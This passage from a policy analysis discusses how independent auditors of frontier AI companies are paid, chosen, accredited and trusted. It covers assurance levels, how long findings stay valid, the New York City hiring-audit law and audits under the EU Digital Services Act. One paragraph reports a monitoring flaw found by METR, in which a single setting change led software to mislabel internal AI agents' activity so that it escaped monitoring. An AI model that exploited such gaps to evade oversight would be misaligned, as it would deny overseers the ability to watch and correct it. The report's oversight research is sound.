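One defence of METR is that there are few experts to choose from. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. An auditor with no friends in the industry might also be unable to tell a good explanation from a bad one. METR publishes the terms of its work, discloses conflicts of interest it can't remove and, under the October agreement, can report unfavourable findings without Anthropic's permission.

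METR has also reported findings unfavourable to Anthropic. In May, it criticised the survey behind part of Anthropic's February risk report, and in November it found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR much more access after the May review, which suggests it was not looking for a lenient evaluator.

This is fairly good evidence that METR isn't simply telling Anthropic what it wants to hear. But it comes from a year when Anthropic was asking the whole industry to accept evaluators and preparing to sell shares to the public, so expelling METR would have been very embarrassing. Anthropic may be less tolerant when fewer people are watching. Gyges therefore seems right that METR is no substitute for a bank supervisor, though its reports can still be honest and useful. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review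 its conflicts of interest publicly, which would be cheap and might answer some of the criticism.

### Other ways to pay and choose auditors

Anthropic agrees that it shouldn't be paying its evaluators directly. It would prefer the money to come from a common pool or from governments, but Stanciuc reports that it is paying Accenture because neither source exists yet. A regulator could create a pool by charging every large developer a levy, perhaps in proportion to the computing power it uses for training. The levy should be compulsory because, with only six or so contributors, any company that left a voluntary pool would take a large share of the budget with it.

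A shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Anthropic expects to invest a billion dollars over five years. That is $200 million a year, enough to pay $500,000 each to 400 people, more than ten times METR's staff. Finding and training 400 people who could do the job would take much longer than funding them.

A pool doesn't help much if the developer still picks the auditor. The regulator could instead choose at random from qualified auditors with no serious conflict of interest, and let the developer object only for stated reasons, such as an auditor's work for a rival. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators, and that OpenAI supports. Such a law would stop developers from going without evaluators, but it would also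 have to settle who chooses them. Until there is a law, a developer could sign a contract of several years with its auditor that doesn't let it cancel over an unfavourable report.

Cooling-off periods limit how soon people can move between auditor and developer. US law makes an accounting firm wait a year before auditing a company that hired its finance chief from the team that did its last audit. An AI regulator could bar people from auditing a recent employer and from taking a job at a company they have just audited. The second rule seems more useful, because the hope of a well-paid job could make an auditor more lenient. It also wouldn't immediately reduce the number of available auditors, whereas a long ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who know best where to look.

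Avani Desai argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) for something like an accreditation body, which would check auditors' competence and impartiality before they could work. She points out that the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and independent reviews of auditors' work.

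Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit if developers had to buy them. She may still be right about the accord, but this is a reason to be careful about who writes the entry requirements. Existing audit firms might prefer rules that favour experience of corporate controls over the ability to investigate a model, though Desai says auditors need both. Auditors' work also has to be checked after they are accredited, since every auditor in the Gujarat study had a certificate.

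After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit overseer that decides who may audit listed companies in the United States, investigates auditors and can fine them. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former heads of the country's financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. An equivalent body for AI could repeat a random sample of each auditor's checks, much as the engineering colleges did. It would need the legal power to see the same confidential records as the auditors, and it would have to hire from the same small group of experts.

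Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report from September that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body of their own. The idea followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Elon Musk suggested instead that American and Chinese companies test each other's models. Competitors would have the expertise and little reason to be lenient, but they would also have an incentive to exaggerate a rival's faults and learn its secrets.

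FINRA depends on fees from the firms it regulates, which alone would make it a poor model. But brokers can't opt out of regulation, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and must approve its rules. Without similar supervision, AI developers would control the body that judges them. The body in CNN's report would test models before release, so a developer could satisfy it without disclosing payslips or data contracts.

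## How much confidence an audit gives, and what follows from it

A careful, independent auditor can still be wrong, so readers need to know how far to trust a finding. Assurance, the justified confidence that an audit gives them, is a matter of degree and depends mainly on the chance that the auditor would have noticed if the developer's claim were false.

Suppose p is the probability that a claim is true before anyone audits it, and m is the chance that the auditor would miss a false one. If the auditor never rejects a true claim, the probability that a claim is true once it has passed is

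p / (p + (1 − p)m)

Suppose 80% of developers' claims on some subject are true. If an auditor misses 10% of the false ones, a pass raises the probability that a claim is true from 80% to about 98%. If the auditor misses 90%, a pass raises it only to about 82%.

The same audit can have a low miss rate for honest mistakes and a high one for deception. Someone who compares a developer's records with its promises may catch most honest mistakes, because nobody had a reason to remove them from the records. A developer that is lying has probably removed the evidence before the audit. A pass might therefore be strong evidence that the developer wasn't careless, but almost no evidence that it wasn't cheating.

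### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that reflect this difference. A level describes how confident the auditor is, whatever the verdict, so an auditor could in principle have high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

AAL-1, or limited assurance, typically takes a few weeks' work on one AI system. The auditor tests several versions of it, with and without its safety filters, reads selected documents and interviews key staff. They accept most of the company's statements without checking them, including those about training. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or an obvious mismatch between a policy and the documents. It would miss subtler errors and any deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit at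 all.

An AAL-2 audit, which gives moderate assurance, takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditor has checked. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads logs and records of decisions, and asks staff in several departments whether they follow the written policies. The auditor also checks that the company has deployed the same model it provided for testing. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. But the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't deceiving anyone, so they would probably miss a secret training run.

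At AAL-3, high assurance, the lead auditor stays for several years and can examine any system, document or decision, including the models' weights and all the training data. The auditor also tracks the company's computing power to look for undeclared training. This access would expose most deliberate concealment. The auditor still has to trust that the monitoring tools work, so a company that had tampered with them might not be caught. At this level, the company can't pay the auditor, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports.

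AAL-4, very high assurance, is for a company that might take every opportunity to cheat and has plenty of money to do it. Several teams work separately, with no shared dependencies. They make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. A government might want this much assurance before relying on a rival country's compliance with an AI treaty. Even then, the company could cheat in a way that nobody had anticipated.

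| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | When it might be feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already, with some early pilots complete |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

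The proposal describes these costs as very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### Whether embedded evaluators change the picture

Embedded evaluators now have some of the access that AAL-3 requires. In a three-week trial at Anthropic, for example, METR's researcher found that changing one setting made the company's software mislabel the activity of internal AI agents, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor at AAL-1 would almost certainly have missed it.

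They also point out that the early embedded assessments were short, involved few people and examined little of what the companies did. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR's later work at Anthropic lasted longer but concentrated on how much AI was speeding up research.

AAL-2 therefore looks feasible for particular questions, at about the time Brundage and colleagues expected. Nobody has yet provided AAL-3 for a whole company. That would require authority to examine anything for years, whereas Anthropic can still end METR's access. OpenAI's first steps are more modest. It signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised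 in September.

Charnock and colleagues go further, recommending that assessments run continuously and that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. This would come closer to AAL-3. But they focus on the risks of companies' internal use of AI, so even a very thorough assessment of this kind might not cover the training data or what raters earn.

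### When a finding expires

A finding can be correct when the auditor makes it and wrong a month later. Suppose the developer has a 5% chance each week of changing something that makes the finding false. The finding then has about a 26% chance (0.95²⁶) of still being true after six months, and about a 7% chance after a year. At that rate, an annual certificate would be misleading for much of the year it covers.

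Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company about as often as it changes. An auditor might review how managers make decisions once or twice a year, and review training and safety measures whenever there is a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the model's settings and public behaviour, and alert the auditor to changes.

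An auditor should also state the assumptions each finding depends on and the changes that would cancel it. If an auditor finds that a chatbot won't help make weapons, that finding should lapse when the developer changes the model's weights, filters or standing instructions. A finding that all the training data was licensed should lapse when the developer adds a new collection. A finding that managers take testers' concerns seriously may depend on one conscientious manager, in which case it should lapse if that manager leaves.

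It is less clear how large a change has to be to invalidate a finding. Developers update their systems constantly, so if every change invalidated a finding, no finding would last. But if the developer decides which changes count, it has a reason to call them all minor. The auditor should therefore list in advance the changes that would count, although the AI industry has no agreed standard for this.

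Auditing conduct has the advantage that findings about the past last longer. If a developer tested a model before releasing it in March, nothing the developer does in June can change that. New evidence might show that the auditor was mistaken, but the finding doesn't go out of date.

Readers can use these conditions only if they can see them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends ending every evaluation with a public statement, with required sections on the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report.

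### Three claims and the evidence for them

Brundage and colleagues designed their levels for claims about safety and security, but an auditor can apply the same reasoning to other claims, such as a developer's claim that it ran the promised tests before release, paid its raters the promised wage and used no pirated books.

The claim about tests is the easiest to support. The auditor would list the tests the company promised in the version of its safety framework that applied at the time, and find a dated log for each. The auditor could use a hash to confirm that staff had tested the same model they released. The auditor would also repeat a sample of the tests and ask the people who originally ran them whether anything had been left out. This is roughly AAL-2. One of the proposal's sample conclusions for that level is that a company followed its release procedure for a particular model.

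Some doubt would remain. Staff could have backdated the logs, unless they had sent hashes of them to someone outside the company at the time. They could also have run a test ten times and kept the best result. "Release" is ambiguous, because a company's engineers may use a model for weeks before the public does. The auditor would have shown that the tests took place, but little about how good they were.

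Checking the claim about wages needs no new technology, but vendors and subcontractors would have to cooperate. The auditor would choose raters at random from their lists of accounts, compare pay with hours (including unpaid waiting) and interview some of the raters away from their managers. If 300 randomly chosen raters had all earned the promised wage, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of those on the lists had earned less. If the lists contained 20,000 people, up to about 200 could still be underpaid, so the auditor could not confirm that every rater had earned the promised wage.

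This would also give moderate assurance. The main doubt is whether the lists are complete, since they might leave out people who work through someone else's account. The payroll also wouldn't show whether a supervisor demands part of each worker's wage back in cash.

The developer's claim not to have used pirated books is the hardest of the three to check, because it is a claim that something never happened. The auditor first has to settle what "used" means. The developer might mean that nobody at the company ever downloaded a pirated book, or only that no released model trained on one. To check the second, narrower meaning, the auditor could use software to search the training files for titles known to be in pirate libraries, then look for a receipt for each match. The auditor would also read the download logs and talk to people who worked on the data, including some who have left. The auditor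 could also expose a false claim by getting the model to recite a book.

Searching part of the training data isn't enough to show that it contained no pirated books. If 200 of a million book files were pirated, a random sample of 5,000 would miss all of them about 37% of the time. At AAL-2, an auditor typically sees only part of the data, so could report only that a search of certain files found no pirated books. To support the claim that there were none, the auditor would need all the data and a check for undeclared training runs, which means AAL-3.

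Even at that level, a receipt might be misleading. A developer that downloaded a book in 2021 and bought a copy in 2024 would have a receipt, so the auditor has to compare the dates. The developer might also have trained on text from another company's model, which was trained on pirated books. Whether that breaks the promise depends on the promise's wording.

### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

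A finding can be well supported and still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Casper, Singh and colleagues, attempts to measure how often companies respond to findings. It covers 1,120 distinct findings from 449 reports on frontier AI that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

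The researchers classified 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning that they came from empirical work on an identifiable model or developer and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. They had also set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 findings met them.

They then looked for each company's response. A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific and proportionate fix, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

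The study couldn't count flaws that companies may have fixed quietly to avoid helping attackers, or fixed publicly without crediting the people who found them. On these figures alone, developers might have acted on anything from 14% of the findings to all of them, so the figures don't show that developers ignored 154 serious problems. Some cases are also hard to classify, such as Anthropic's change to its threshold for AI-accelerated research after METR had criticised it.

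The low number of documented responses is still a problem, because outsiders can't tell an unannounced fix from no fix. Developers could solve much of this with little effort by replying to each finding. Charnock and colleagues want every developer to make a senior employee accountable for the response, publish which recommendations it will adopt, and report on its progress. They also want serious unresolved concerns referred to the company's board or another oversight body. Evaluators could then return to check the fixes, as inspectors do in some other industries.

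### New York City's law on hiring software

Governments can also make audits compulsory, but New York City's experience shows that this isn't enough. Since July 2023, employers there have had to get a yearly independent audit of certain software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must post the results online and tell applicants that they use the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and sex:

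impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

If the software advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. But the city's law only requires employers to publish the ratio, and doesn't forbid a low one. Cen and Alur note that the law also leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

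Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers as job applicants might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same program and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might have decided that the law didn't cover it, might still be looking for an auditor, might have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or might have withheld a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance",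 meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer that posts no audit is breaking the law.

Nearly all the published reports showed ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. They had a reason not to, because a discrimination case can cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law turned out to be weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review of the responsible city agency that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached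 the agency. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

With a small change to the law, the city could require every large employer to state whether it uses software the law covers and, if it thinks its software is exempt, to explain why. Saying nothing or making a false statement would then be a breach. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count it against an AI developer if it refuses access without a good reason. Illinois's new audit law may also avoid some of New York's trouble, because it applies to a small number of large developers that should be fairly easy to identify.

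### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter about what happens after an audit. The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must recommend changes in the last two cases. The platform then has a month to say how it will carry out the recommendations or explain why it won't. It must eventually publish the audit report and its response, though it can remove confidential information.

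The first reports came out in late 2024, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms that the platforms had hired. The auditors found the platforms compliant with many of their duties and identified failures in others. But several auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. This caution was perhaps sensible when a regulator was about to decide the same question, but it left the public without an auditor's conclusion where it had most reason to want one.

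These audits show that a law can get companies to respond to findings in writing, but not how much the platforms' conduct improved, since a platform can describe a change without making it. The next year's auditor can check whether the platform made the change, which is a good reason to make audits annual.

### Do audits lend companies credibility they haven't earned?

Weak audits can do harm if people trust them too much, a problem critics call audit-washing. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. It says New York's law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

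*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on an online forum, makes the more fundamental objection that evaluators reverse the burden of proof by letting companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. The post points out that the UK AI Security Institute says its own evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety.

This is a fair criticism of a system in which companies can release anything that nobody has proved dangerous. But it is an objection to the law, and better audits would be useful whether the law required proof of danger or proof of safety. A government could forbid the release of a model until an auditor had given high assurance that it was safe. Nobody can yet provide AAL-3, so such a rule would currently amount to a ban on new frontier models. The critics might welcome a ban, but whether to impose one is a separate decision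 from whether to have audits.

There is also good evidence that some audits lead to fixes. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, warn that companies' internal audits can give false assurance, but note that early outside audits of facial recognition and criminal risk scores fuelled campaigns that sometimes changed the systems. In 2018, for example, researchers showed that software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. Within seven months, all three companies had released new versions that made far fewer of these mistakes. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, still misjudged the gender of more than 20% of darker-skinned women. That comparison suggests that much of the improvement came from the audit rather than from general progress in the technology.

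Those researchers named the companies and published error rates that anyone could measure again. The factories in Gujarat also cut their pollution when audits became more honest, but a regulator there could punish the worst offenders. Audits of AI developers often lack both advantages, because much of the evidence is confidential and in most places no regulator has to act on the result.

The danger of audit-washing is greatest when a company advertises a pass without saying how much the auditor took on trust. In the example at the start of this section, a pass from an auditor who would miss 90% of lies should raise a reader's confidence from 80% to 82%. A reader who assumes the auditor would miss only 10% will be 98% confident, which gives the company credibility it hasn't earned. An auditor can guard against this with a contract that forbids the company to advertise the result without its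 scope, level of assurance and expiry conditions, and that lets the auditor correct the company publicly if it does.
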